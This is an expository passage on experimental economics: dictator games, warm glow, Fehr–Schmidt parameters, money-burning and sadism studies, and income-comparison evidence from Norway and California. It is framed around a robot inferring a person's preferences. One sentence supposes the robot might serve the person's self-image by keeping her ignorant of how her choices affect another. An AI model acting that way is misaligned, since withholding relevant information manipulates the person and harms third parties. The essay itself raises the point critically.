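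This is hard to reconcile with a stable utility function over payoffs. If Alice's favourite choice in the first game is to give 2 dollars, she can still do that in the second game, with the same payoffs for both people. With the well-behaved preferences that Andreoni and Miller found, options get worse for her as they move away from her favourite, so taking a dollar should appeal to her even less than giving nothing. Adding the option to take should change only the behaviour of people who would have given nothing in the first game.

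Nicholas Bardsley's *Dictator Game Giving* (2008) also found that people became less generous once they could take a partner's money. One possible explanation is that people judge an option by its alternatives, so giving nothing seems mean if they could only have given, but decent if they could have taken money. Another is that they look for clues about what the experimenter expects, and infer that they should give when giving is the only possible action. Bardsley thought his data favoured the second explanation. If he is right, some of the measured altruism exists only in the laboratory.

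In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang varied what dictators knew about the other person's payoffs. In the basic version, a dictator could take 6 dollars and leave the other person 1, or take 5 and leave 5. About three quarters chose the equal division. In another version, the dictator still got 6 dollars from the first option and 5 from the second, but did not know whether the other person's payoffs were the same as before or swapped. Dictators could click a button to find out for free, but 44 per cent didn't. Among the 16 dictators whose options were the same as in the basic version, only six chose the equal division.

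A dictator who gives up 1 dollar so that someone else gets 4 appears to value the other person's money at least a quarter as much as her own. If she really did, she would click to see the recipient's payoffs, because the information is free and might change her decision. Some of the apparent generosity in the basic version must therefore come from something other than concern for the recipient, such as a wish not to see oneself as selfish. A robot that served this wish in Alice might do best to keep her ignorant of how her choices affect Bob, which would not help him.

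An observer can also misread someone who keeps money. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues in which students invested money at a high or low rate of return, assigned by chance, and then divided the joint proceeds in pairs. The researchers estimated that 44 per cent of the students thought equal shares were fair, 38 per cent thought shares should follow the amounts invested, and 18 per cent thought each person should keep what their own investment had produced, including any gain from luck. A student in the last group who was assigned a high rate and gave nothing may care about fairness as much as anyone else.

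Competition can completely hide people's dislike of inequality. Suppose a proposer offers 3 per cent of a sum to two people and will pay it to whichever of them accepts. If each expects the other to accept, refusing won't prevent the unequal result, so even people who strongly dislike inequality will take the money. Fehr and Charness point out that the same people would turn down the offer if they faced the proposer alone. An observer who saw only the competitive version would think they were selfish.

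### Warm glow

James Andreoni's *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) proposed that people also value the act of giving, apart from what it achieves. He called this feeling warm glow. In his model, a donor's utility depends on her own consumption, the total the cause receives and the size of her own gift. A pure altruist cares only about the first two. If, for example, a tax takes a dollar from her and gives it to the cause, she will cut her own gift by a dollar, since the cause still receives the same total. A donor who feels warm glow will cut her gift by less.

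Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman tested whether people give for the satisfaction of giving itself in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (2008). They gave each participant 10 dollars and asked her to choose a charity. She was told that the charity would receive exactly 10 dollars whatever she gave, because each dollar she donated would reduce the experimenters' contribution by a dollar. A participant who cared only about her own money and the amount the charity received would have kept everything, yet 57 per cent donated, and the average gift was about 2 dollars. Some may have misunderstood the rule or felt that the experimenters expected a gift, so 2 dollars may overstate the warm glow.

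Warm glow would mislead Robbie, because Alice might give Bob money even if her caring factor is zero. If Alice cares about Bob, Robbie could please her by helping him, but if she gives for the warm glow, she wants to be the one who helps.

### The Fehr–Schmidt function

In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that has become the standard way to summarise such games. If x_A and x_B are Alice's and Bob's money, her utility is

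U_A = x_A − α × max(x_B − x_A, 0) − β × max(x_A − x_B, 0)

Only one of the last two terms applies at a time. When Alice is behind, she loses α for every dollar of the gap, and when she is ahead, she loses β. Economists often call α envy and β guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β and that β lies between 0 and 1. If β were above 1, Alice would throw away her own money to reduce her lead.

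Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of these parameters from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467 (95 per cent interval 0.302 to 0.642) and the average β was 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). A person with these values who is ahead would give up a dollar only if the other person received slightly more than 2 dollars. She would give nothing in an ordinary dictator game, where the recipient gets exactly what the dictator gives up and only people with a β above 0.5 share. Real dictators do give, so people must differ widely from the average.

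The estimates also depend on the game. In a slightly larger version of the dataset cited by Fehr and Charness, the average α is 0.27 in dictator games and 0.73 in games where both people make decisions, while the average β is 0.39 in the former and 0.21 in the latter. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that α also reflects a wish to repay unkindness when both people make decisions. Dictator games are the better guide to what people want when nobody has provoked them.

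Even there, α does not measure envy alone, and β does not measure guilt alone. Suppose again that Alice's envy applies only when she is behind and her pride only when she is ahead, and let a dollar be one unit of well-being. Her weights on her own money and Bob's are then 1 + E and C − E when she is behind, and 1 + P and C − P when she is ahead. Both pairs add up to 1 + C. The weights in the Fehr–Schmidt function always add up to 1, so dividing by 1 + C gives

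α = (E − C) / (1 + C)

β = (C − P) / (1 + C)

Both parameters are therefore net figures. An Alice with C = 0.5, E = 0.25 and P = 0 has the same α (−1/6) and β (1/3) as an Alice with C = 0.8, E = 0.5 and P = 0.2. The second Alice's utility is always 1.2 times the first's, so the two make the same choices whether they are ahead or behind.

The pooled averages have the same problem, because they fit both a person with a caring factor of about 0.5, no pride and an envy of 1.2, and one with a caring factor of 1, a pride of 0.34 and an envy of 1.93. The average β does imply a caring factor of at least 0.49 if people give when they are ahead because they care about the recipient, and if pride is never negative. These assumptions are needed because a person who dislikes being ahead but has no affection for the recipient would also have a positive β.

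Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then share the proceeds or keep them. When the first player started with twice as much money, the frequency of sharing fell from 44.1 to 20.3 per cent, as aversion to inequality predicts. Such a fall suggests that envy has a larger weight than pride, but it doesn't show how large either is or how much affection they offset.

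### Choices between two other people

An experimenter could try to avoid rivalry by fixing Alice's own payment and asking her to choose between giving money to Bob and giving it to Carol. Suppose Bob has more than Alice, Carol has less, and Alice cares about them equally. A dollar for Bob is then worth C − E to her, and a dollar for Carol is worth C − P. These values are 0.25 and 0.5 for the first Alice, and 0.3 and 0.6 for the second. Both Alices value a dollar for Carol twice as much as a dollar for Bob, so their choices still do not distinguish them.

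This calculation assumes that Alice adds her comparisons with Bob and Carol. In groups of more than two, Fehr and Schmidt average the comparisons instead. If we average the envy and pride terms, the first Alice values Carol's dollar 1.33 times as much as Bob's, and the second values it 1.27 times as much. An observer could then tell the two Alices apart by their choices, but only if the observer already knew how Alice combines comparisons.

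It also doesn't help to remove the comparisons, for example by making Alice an outsider who doesn't measure herself against Bob or Carol. Her weights on Bob's and Carol's dollars are then both C, so she will choose whichever option gives them more in total, whether C is 0.5 or 0.8. Her choices show that she wishes them well, but not how much of her own money she would give up for them.

A more promising method uses a benefit that doesn't affect Alice's envy, such as dental treatment for Bob. If she is behind him, a dollar's worth of treatment for him is worth C to her, while a dollar of her own is worth 1 + E. The first Alice would pay up to 40 cents for it and the second up to 53 cents. Together with their choices about cash, these amounts would reveal both C and E, provided the observer already knew that the treatment didn't affect their envy.

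Choices about how to divide money between other people better show whether someone values equality for its own sake. If Alice makes Bob and Carol equal even though this lowers their total, and her own position is the same either way, her reason can't be envy or pride. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel included such choices in experiments with about 380 economics and business students. According to Fehr and Charness, Engelmann and Strobel concluded that the students wanted to raise the total and help the worst off, and that a dislike of inequality mattered only when it favored the same choice. Later studies found that people outside economics put more weight on equality.

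### Measuring individuals

Andreoni and Miller's participants were economics students too, so their figures are limited evidence about everyone else. Fehr and Charness compare student samples with broader ones, using a test by Rudolf Kerschbamer in which people repeatedly choose between an equal division of money and an unequal one. Some of the unequal divisions put the chooser ahead and others put her behind, so the test shows whether the weight she gives the other person's money is positive, negative or zero in each position.

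| Type | Weight on the other person's money | Students | Broad samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Positive in at least one position, negative in neither | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequality averse | Positive when ahead, negative when behind | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Envious or spiteful | Negative in at least one position, positive in neither | 2–10% | 8–14% |
| Selfish | Zero in both positions | 29–58% | 5–20% |

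Selfish people are much rarer in the broad samples, mainly because far more people there dislike inequality. The wide ranges leave the exact shares uncertain. The types are also based on net weights, so both Alices from the earlier example count as altruistic, although one is twice as envious as the other. For the same reason, the envious or spiteful group could include sadists as well as people who only want to be ahead.

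Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tried to measure the motives separately. They had 73 students repeatedly choose between two divisions of points and predict one another's choices. Each payoff was a random number from 1 to 5, so the choices covered many more combinations than a standard dictator game. The researchers compared 526 utility functions, penalising the more complicated ones. The best-ranked function has separate weights for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and three exponents that let larger payoffs or gaps count more or less than proportionally. Andreoni and Miller's function ranked 255th and Fehr and Schmidt's 292nd.

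The average weight on a student's own points was 0.68, compared with 0.05 for altruism. Guilt averaged 0.26 and envy 0.02, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The students, too, expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead. Stanley and colleagues also report that people valued their own payoffs roughly nine times as much as a stranger's, but this figure comes from only 30 students, after the researchers excluded those with negative weights. The students knew they might meet the same partner again, so some of their kindness may have been strategic.

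One third of the students had a negative altruism weight, which Stanley and colleagues interpret as sadism or spite. Kerschbamer's test, which classed 2 to 10 per cent of people as spiteful, measures something different. A student with a slightly negative altruism weight and a larger guilt weight would still help someone who had less than she did, so the test would not count her as spiteful.

It is also doubtful whether the new method separates altruism from envy. If all the exponents were 1, one could add the same amount to a student's altruism and envy and subtract it from her self-interest and guilt without changing her utility. This is the same exchange that makes the two Alices indistinguishable, since guilt in this function is negative pride. In the winning function, only the exponents distinguish the motives. In simulations where the function was correct by construction, the correlation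 between estimated and true values was 0.86 for altruism and 0.71 for envy, but only 0.37 for the exponent on gaps.

Among the real students, those with more altruism also tended to have more envy, with a correlation of 0.46. People may really differ in this way, or the fitting procedure may have raised both weights together when the data were not enough to separate them. A different function described 37 of the 73 students better than the one that fit best overall. Because it uses a single exponent, a change in altruism can be exactly offset by a change in envy, so even unlimited choices of this kind would not reveal how much of each those students felt.

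## Laboratory games in which people pay to destroy others' money

Someone who keeps everything in a dictator game, or takes a dollar when the rules allow it, may simply want the money. Experimenters test whether people want others to have less by letting them destroy a stranger's money without gaining any themselves.

### Burning money after an unfair start

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Zizzo and Oswald describe an experiment at Warwick University with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Each player first spent ten rounds betting an allowance in an experimental currency. The two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet received 130 units a round and the other two received 100. The favoured pair then got a gift of 500 units, which the computer announced to everyone. By then they averaged about 11 pounds each, and the others about 6.

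Each player then had one chance to anonymously "eliminate" any amount of the others' money, which economists call burning. Burning a pound cost between 2 and 25 pence, depending on the session. Neither a selfish player nor an altruist should burn anything, yet 62.5 per cent of players did, and the average player lost almost half her earnings. Confusion explains little of this, since 58 per cent of the players who seemed to understand the rules and had also heard a spoken explanation still burned money.

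Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to deter almost everyone. Players did burn less at that price, an average of 525 units compared with 940 at the lower prices, but about as many of them burned something. If people weigh their own money against other people's, the higher price should have made some of them stop altogether.

Most players burned at least as much money belonging to the richest of the other three players as to the second richest, and at least as much belonging to the second richest as to the poorest. Zizzo and Oswald call this rank egalitarianism, and found it in 81 per cent of the poorer players and 71 per cent of the richer ones. Some of the pattern would arise by chance, since richer players have more money for others to burn, but simulated players who burned at random showed it much more weakly.

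This looks like envy, but the disadvantaged players also responded to how others had got their money. They burned roughly one extra unit for each unit that someone had received as a gift, and much less for each unit won. Envy alone would not produce this difference, because a pound makes its owner equally rich wherever it came from. In the Warwick experiment nearly all the rich players had also received gifts, which makes envy hard to separate from resentment of undeserved gains. *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo 2016) describes a companion experiment that varied advantage and desert separately. Players were more hostile when the advantage was arbitrary than when it came from a fairer procedure.

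The favoured players did not specifically target money that others had received as gifts. About 15 per cent of the favoured players who burned money burned the poorer pair at least as much as they burned the other favoured player, which none of the disadvantaged burners did. One favoured player "fried them first" because, the player explained, the others were bound to burn someone who had both received a gift and won the most.

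Such revenge may even have been free, because no balance could fall below zero and a player who expected to lose everything saved nothing by not burning. But Zizzo and Oswald found that burners were no more likely than other players to end up bankrupt. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* describes a later version in which everyone chose but the computer carried out the decisions of only one player, picked at random. A player's burning therefore took effect only if nobody had burned her. Almost half still burned, and three quarters of the players were rank egalitarian.

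### Destruction that chance could explain

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove every ordinary reason for destroying someone else's money. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by filling in questionnaires about magazine advertisements. In each round a student filled in a random number of them, from one to three, so partners had equal expected earnings. Each could then destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's money without losing any money or time themselves. Pairs stayed together for up to ten rounds.

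In the open version, a student who lost money knew that her partner had destroyed it. In the hidden version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount between zero and 1.60 euros, so she usually could not tell who was responsible. Students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions in the open version and 39.4 per cent in the hidden one. In both versions, destruction jumped in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate.

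Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the hidden destruction to a pleasure in being nasty. Students with low earnings, who could expect to be poorer than their partners, destroyed no more than other students, which is evidence against envy. Students also did not destroy more after a large loss, so they were probably not avenging it. Abbink and Sadrieh acknowledge that students may still have expected their partners to be nasty and retaliated in advance.

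When destroying money is free, what someone chooses is also weak evidence of how strong their motive is. If Alice is completely indifferent to Bob, she might destroy his money or leave it alone on a whim. If she puts even a tiny negative weight on his money, Russell's formula implies that she should destroy all she can. But in the hidden version, the Tilburg students destroyed 20.4 per cent of the maximum overall, so those who destroyed anything destroyed only about half of what they could. They may have held back because a very large loss would have given them away, or they may have wanted to destroy only some of the money.

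Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the students behaved better in the open version. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews a version by Abbink and Herrmann that people played only once, where destroying money cost a fifth of the damage. In the hidden condition 25.8 per cent destroyed money, compared with 10 per cent in the open one. Since victims had no later round in which to retaliate, some players must have cared what the victim would think. An excuse made bad behaviour easier, as it did for the dictators who chose not to learn how their decisions affected the other person.

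### What each motive predicts

The possible motives differ in whose money a person would destroy and in what should make her stop.

| Motive | Whose money she destroys | What should make her stop |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | That of people richer than she is | Being ahead |
| Rivalry | That of richer people and of those close behind her | A secure lead |
| Sadism | Anyone's, whatever their rank | A high enough price |
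| Fairness | That of people who gained undeservedly | A fair procedure |
| Retaliation | That of people who have harmed her, or whom she expects to | Knowing that they have not and cannot |
| Boredom | Anyone's | Something else to do |
| Pleasing the experimenter | Anyone's | Other ways to take part |

In Russell's formula, pride makes every loss by a poorer person equally welcome. The table is based instead on a rival who cares most about her rank, and so about whoever might overtake her. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes a real case in which people near the bottom of the income distribution often oppose redistribution because those below them might catch up.

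In some games, people attack far more often when their partner could also attack them. In Abbink and de Haan's first-strike game (also reviewed by Jeon and Mago), a player can pay to wipe out her partner's earnings and stop him from striking back. The destruction rate was 77.8 per cent when both players could strike, but nobody struck when only one could. In a simpler game by Simunovic and colleagues, about half struck when both could and 4 per cent when only one could. When the experimenters offered a purely defensive option, most of those who would have struck chose it instead.

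But striking first in these games is self-defence, because a disabled opponent cannot attack. In Abbink and Sadrieh's game the partners choose at the same moment, so destroying Bob's money does nothing to protect Alice's. Expecting an attack can only give her a reason for revenge. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden condition, 56.3 per cent of those who destroyed money expected their partners to do the same, so revenge for an expected attack cannot explain the rest. It may not explain all of the 56.3 per cent either, because nasty people may assume that everyone else is like them.

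Games in which only one person can destroy money are a better test, but their results vary. Besides the figures of zero and 4 per cent, Jeon and Mago cite 15.5 per cent in a study by Kessler and colleagues. In their own experiment with Chowdhury, more than 400 Americans could reduce a stranger's income at no cost or risk to themselves. About 11 per cent did so when they knew nothing about the stranger. Fear therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the destruction in two-sided games.

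Revenge for actual harm is easier to see in vendetta games, where two players take turns and can pay to raid each other. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies, which had 24,086 participants in total. In vendetta games, players attacked in 60 per cent of decisions, the highest rate of any type of game in the paper.

**Envy and fairness.** When Karakostas and colleagues combined the studies and allowed for differences between them, players whom the experimenters had put at a disadvantage were no more destructive than others. This does not support a simple explanation based on envy. Fair procedures lowered the frequency of destruction by about 9 percentage points in money-burning and joy-of-destruction games. The result on inequality is weak evidence because the studies differ so much, but it is consistent with the disadvantaged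 Warwick players' hostility towards gifts.

People also punish unfairness when the target is not to blame for it. In an experiment by Grosch and Rau that Jeon and Mago describe, some workers earned nothing because a discriminatory pay rule ignored their performance. They destroyed more of the money of paid workers, who had not made the rule, than unpaid workers did under fairer rules. In another experiment, people gave up money to reduce the pay of those who had used a large language model for a task, apparently because they saw this as an unfair shortcut.

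Takahashi and Tanaka ran a similar test in Japan during the pandemic, when the government had asked some businesses to close. Participants paid to cut donations to shops that had stayed open. But they stopped punishing these shops when they learned that the shops followed safety rules or were close to bankruptcy, whereas a sadist would have had no reason to stop.

**Rivalry.** The favoured burners at Warwick who targeted poorer players could have been protecting their lead or, just as plausibly, retaliating against burning they expected. Jauernig and colleagues had people compete before playing a destruction game. Jeon and Mago report that winners destroyed more of the losers' money than other losers did, which envy cannot explain. Rivalry might explain it, although a follow-up by Jauernig and Uhl attributed destruction after competition to a mixture of spite and fear.

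Players may burn money out of boredom if the laboratory gives them only one button to press. Abbink and Sadrieh's questionnaires kept people occupied between decisions, but gave them nothing else to do during the destruction stage. At Warwick, the experimenters also encouraged players to practise burning on screen, in some sessions for at least ten minutes, which may have led them to think that burning was the point of the exercise.

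When Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer (2022), in *How to prevent destruction*, gave players a parallel activity and described the money as the group's joint property, destruction fell from a substantial amount to almost zero. Relief from boredom probably explains part of the fall, since Jeon and Mago report that the activity significantly reduced destruction, but the new description also contributed.

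Vorlaufer varied anonymity among 480 people in rural Namibia. When the experimenter could identify participants but the other participants could not, 29.8 per cent destroyed money. Only 15.8 per cent did so when they had to tell the experimenter in person what they had done, which suggests that they expected the experimenter to disapprove of destruction rather than welcome it. But the rate was also lower, at 19.4 per cent, when the experimenter could not identify them either, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much people destroy to please the experimenter.

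Overall, fairness is the best-supported explanation when players start out unequal, and the expectation of being harmed is the best-supported one when both players can attack. Neither explains much about the Americans who reduced a stranger's income for nothing. They could have acted out of sadism, but also out of boredom, since destroying the money cost them nothing.

### Cruelty without money

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for sadism in a setting where envy and fairness have no role. They offered 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing live pill bugs, helping to kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. The bugs were named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe.

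Nearly 27 per cent chose to kill the bugs themselves. Students who agreed more strongly with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting" were more likely to do so. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on sadism had roughly twice the odds of choosing a crueller job, after adjusting for gender, fear of bugs and other personality traits. Sensitivity to disgust did not explain the result. Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs also reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose another job.

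The sample was small, however, and the link between sadism and job choice was statistically significant only with adjustments for gender and fear of bugs. The 27 per cent is also not an estimate of how many people are sadists, because Buckels and colleagues deliberately left out any pleasant or neutral job, which most students would have chosen.

In a second experiment, with another 71 students, the victim was supposedly human. Students raced a fictitious opponent to press a button, and the winner of each trial could blast the loser with noise. The opponent always chose not to. When blasting was easy, students with high scores for sadism or psychopathy blasted harder. Other students had to choose between forgoing the blast and first doing a dull task, counting letters in nonsense text. Only sadism predicted who would do the task, but after adjustment for the other traits the result fell just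 short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.08). This weaker result came from the closest test of whether people will make an effort to be cruel. The contest may also have brought out rivalry, which the experiment with bugs would not.

A later and much larger project supports the link with sadism but shows that circumstances such as boredom also matter. Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, ran four experiments on boredom with 4,097 people in total. Young (2022), in *People behave more sadistically when they’re bored*, describes one in which 129 people watched either a 20-minute film of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps, with three maggots and a grinder beside them. Only 13 people ground any maggots, and 12 of those people were watching the waterfall.

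In online experiments, participants could change another person's pay while watching a film. When they could raise or lower it, boredom led only people with high sadism scores to cut it. When they could only lower it, boredom increased cuts even among people with the lowest scores. An observer who saw only the second version would mistake many bored people for sadists.

### How common spite is

Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed money about 30 per cent of the times they could. This figure averages games that provoke revenge, fear and resentment to very different degrees, so it does not mean that 30 per cent of people are spiteful. *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, a supplement to the study, reports a rate of 33 per cent in joy-of-destruction games and 22 per cent in money-burning games. If envy were the main motive, one would expect a higher rate in money-burning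 games, since usually only they involve inequality. But the two sets of studies also differ in other ways, including how much it costs to destroy money.

*Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer and colleagues, 2024), a study of harm that also costs the person causing it, is a better guide to the general population. Jeon and Mago report that the study included more than 10,000 people, some of them in nationally representative samples of adults. About 4 per cent chose to destroy others' money when they decided alone, but about 13 per cent did when they decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to them. The rate fell again when group members had to discuss and justify what they did.

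Kerschbamer's test classes 8 to 14 per cent of people in broad samples as envious or spiteful, which is higher than the 4 per cent figure. The difference makes sense if some of those people only mind having less than others.

Hardship seems to make such destruction more common. Prediger and colleagues studied herders in southern Namibia, who again had to pay to destroy another person's money. Forty per cent of those from areas with poor grazing did so, compared with 23 per cent of those from better areas. Among herders who did not expect their partners to destroy any money, the rate was still higher for those from the poorer areas, at 22 per cent compared with 7 per cent.

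None of these figures measures how many people would want someone to suffer severely. A person might burn a stranger's dollar out of boredom but be horrified by real suffering. People who would never burn the dollar may still want a murderer to die in pain.

### One observed act of destruction

Suppose Robbie sees Alice pay 1 dollar to burn 4 of Bob's, and let each dollar be one unit of well-being. Under Russell's formula, the ratio of her weight on Bob's well-being to her weight on her own must be −1/4 or lower. As before, Robbie cannot tell from the ratio whether she is a sadist, a rival, or very rivalrous but fond of Bob. Raising the price until she stopped would measure the ratio more exactly, but would not distinguish these explanations.

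The formula also leaves out several of the motives in the table. Jeon and Mago propose a utility function that lists more of them separately. In simplified notation, Alice destroys Bob's money if

s + a + b × D + r > c

where c is the cost to her and D is the damage to Bob. The term s is what she gains from the change in their relative positions, a is her pleasure in the act itself, b is her pleasure in each unit of damage, and r is her wish to repay harm that Bob has done or that she expects from him. One act of destruction gives Robbie a single inequality with four unknowns.

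Robbie could learn more by changing the situation. If Alice would pay as much to destroy 1 dollar as to destroy 8, she probably enjoys the act more than the damage. This is the malicious counterpart of warm glow, and Robbie could not give her that enjoyment by burning the money for her. If she stops when Bob cannot harm her and never has, retaliation is a likely motive. If she burns his gifts but not his wages, she probably objects to how he got the money. Giving her something else to do, including a chance to add to Bob's money, would help rule out boredom.

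Robbie could try to separate envy from sadism by seeing whether a woman still burns Bob's money once she is richer than he is. An envious woman would stop, but a sadist would continue, and so would a woman who takes pride in being richer. Bob's dental treatment would be a better test. A sadist might pay to cancel his appointment, whereas a woman who is fond of him and envies only his money might pay for the treatment.

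All these tests depend on Alice behaving the same way when Robbie is watching. The Tilburg students destroyed money almost five times as often when the loss could be blamed on chance. A robot that recorded everything Alice did would remove that excuse, and she might leave Bob's money alone for as long as she knew the robot was there.

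## Norway's online tax records and the cost of comparing incomes

Alice can envy Bob only if she has some idea of what he has. In the laboratory, experimenters tell her, but elsewhere people mostly guess at their neighbours' incomes. In 2001 Norway's tax records went online and Norwegians could look these incomes up, which let researchers measure how much such comparisons matter across a whole country.

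### Looking up the neighbours

Norwegian tax records had long been public, but anyone curious about a neighbour had to visit a tax office or find a printed list. Then newspapers put the records on searchable websites, where anyone could look up a person's income by name. Phone apps later ranked users' Facebook friends by what they earned.

In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to study how putting tax records online affected Norwegians' happiness. Richer Norwegians were already happier than poorer ones, and the gap was fairly steady until 2000. After the websites appeared, the happiness gap grew by 29 per cent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. If easier searching caused the whole increase, it accounts for more than a fifth of the happiness gap after 2001. Income comparisons in general probably account for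 a larger share, since people already knew something about one another's incomes.

Many other things changed in Norway during those years, so Perez-Truglia looked at people the websites should not have affected. The gap widened among Norwegians who were likely to have good internet access, but not noticeably among those who weren't. It did not widen in Germany, where tax records had not changed in this way. A general change in the Norwegian economy would not easily produce this pattern, although internet access is only a proxy for having looked someone up.

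These figures measure a gap, so they don't show whether poorer people became less happy, richer people became happier, or both. They also don't separate envy from other causes. Norwegian newspapers reported that children bullied classmates whose parents earned little, and bullying makes a child's life worse regardless of how she feels about richer children.

In 2014 the searches stopped being anonymous. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, anyone who looked up a co-worker's tax record now had to consider that the co-worker could find out. The number of searches fell by almost 90%. Like the students at Tilburg, Norwegians seem to have behaved better when the other person would know what they had done. Perez-Truglia's surveys ended in 2013, so they can't show whether the happiness gap then narrowed.

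### Losses at the bottom and gains at the top

A wider gap would leave total happiness unchanged if the rich gained as much as the poor lost. An experiment tested whether gains and losses balance in this way for pay at work. In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees online. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses to tell them about the website, and surveyed everyone a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19 per cent to almost 50 per cent. Most of the new users looked up people in their own department.

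Among employees paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for another job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. Most of this effect came from the lowest-paid quarter. The email did not make employees paid above the median more satisfied. These averages include many people who ignored the email, so the effect on those who looked up salaries because of it could be more than three times as large.

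Card and colleagues conclude that people lose utility from being paid less than their peers but gain little or nothing from being paid more. In Russell's terms, envy would have a substantial weight and pride almost none. The low-paid became less satisfied, whereas they should have been pleased if they took colleagues' high pay as good news about their own prospects. Some of them may still have become more hopeful.

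Only about a fifth of the employees answered the survey, and those who had received the email were less likely to answer. The researchers had prepared for this by sending some employees at the Los Angeles campus a similar email about a website that listed only top administrators' pay. This second email reduced the response rate at least as much, but did not make low-paid employees less satisfied. The main result is therefore probably not explained by the words "pay inequality" in the email or by a skewed set of replies.

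It is less clear that the low-paid were envious. One of the three questions in the satisfaction measure asked whether the department set pay fairly, so some of their lost satisfaction may be resentment at unfairness, as it was among the disadvantaged players at Warwick. The evidence that pride is weak also has an exception, since better-paid professors did become more satisfied when Card and colleagues compared them with others across the whole campus instead of within their departments. They may have been proud of their pay but judged it against the whole campus.

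An employee's rank in her department predicted her reaction better than how far her pay fell below the median in dollars. This does not fit Russell's formula, in which envy grows with the size of the gap. If Alice cares only about rank, a small pay rise that lets a colleague overtake her makes her worse off, but a large one for a colleague who already earns more does not.

### Asking people which world they prefer

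In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, you earn 50,000 dollars a year and others earn 25,000. In the other, you earn 100,000 and others earn 200,000. About half of the 257 respondents, who were students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health, chose the first, where they would earn half as much but more than everyone else.

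The question was hypothetical, was put to an unusual group of people, and is hard to answer as intended. A respondent who pictures herself among people with twice her income may worry about being outbid for a house, even though the question holds prices fixed. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that answers to such questions depend on how the survey is designed and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. This objection weakens the figure of one half, but it applies less to the employees in California, who were reacting to real salaries.

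Later surveys also disagree about who cares most about relative position. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects such findings, cites one report that women care more about relative income than men do, and a 2005 survey by Solnick and Hemenway that found age, gender and income had no significant influence. The surveys agree somewhat more about which goods people compare. In 1998 people cared a lot about relative attractiveness and intelligence but little about relative vacation time, and in 2005 health and safety were among the things they compared least.

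The largest recent test, *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026), uses Gallup World Poll answers from more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Within a country, income and income rank rise together so closely that it is hard to tell which matters. Comparing countries makes it easier to separate them, because an income that puts a family near the top in a poor country may put it near the bottom in a rich one. At the same absolute income, being at the top of the national distribution rather than the bottom went with a life rating almost one point higher on a ten-point scale. Absolute income made no significant difference once rank was in the model. *A test of the predictive validity of relative versus absolute income* found the same pattern for health and distress in the United States.

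Absolute income mattered as well as rank until Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues adjusted for national health spending, unemployment and other differences between countries. If richer countries use some of their money to buy better hospitals, adjusting for health spending removes part of the benefit of being rich. Rank also stopped predicting well-being when the researchers adjusted incomes for household size. They suggest this is because people compare the incomes they can see, but it could also mean that the finding about rank is fragile.

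Their data offer little support for the lopsided result from California. On average, people gave about one and a half times as much weight to those above them as to those below, but in 55 of 88 countries the two weights did not differ significantly, and the estimates changed from year to year. Rank itself mattered about 80 per cent less in the countries where people volunteered and helped strangers most than in those where they did so least. These findings are all correlations, and being happier may also lead people to earn more.

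Contrary evidence comes from the Netherlands, where a lottery gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders in a randomly chosen postcode. Card and colleagues note that a study by Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found people there were no less happy when their neighbours won. The study also found that people who lived next door to winners, and had not entered the lottery themselves, had more or better cars than similar people elsewhere, so the wins appear to have changed what neighbours bought without measurably lowering their happiness.

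### Goods that people buy to compare

Thorstein Veblen introduced the phrase "conspicuous consumption" in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) for spending that displays wealth to others. Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) introduced the term "positional goods" for things that a growing economy cannot provide for everyone, such as a secluded cottage or a degree that leads to the best jobs. Hirsch compared competition for these goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

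The economist Robert Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that such races cause large, tangible losses as well as bad feelings. His standard example is housing near good schools. If other families pay more for these houses, a family that refuses to ends up with a worse school, even if it has never envied anyone.

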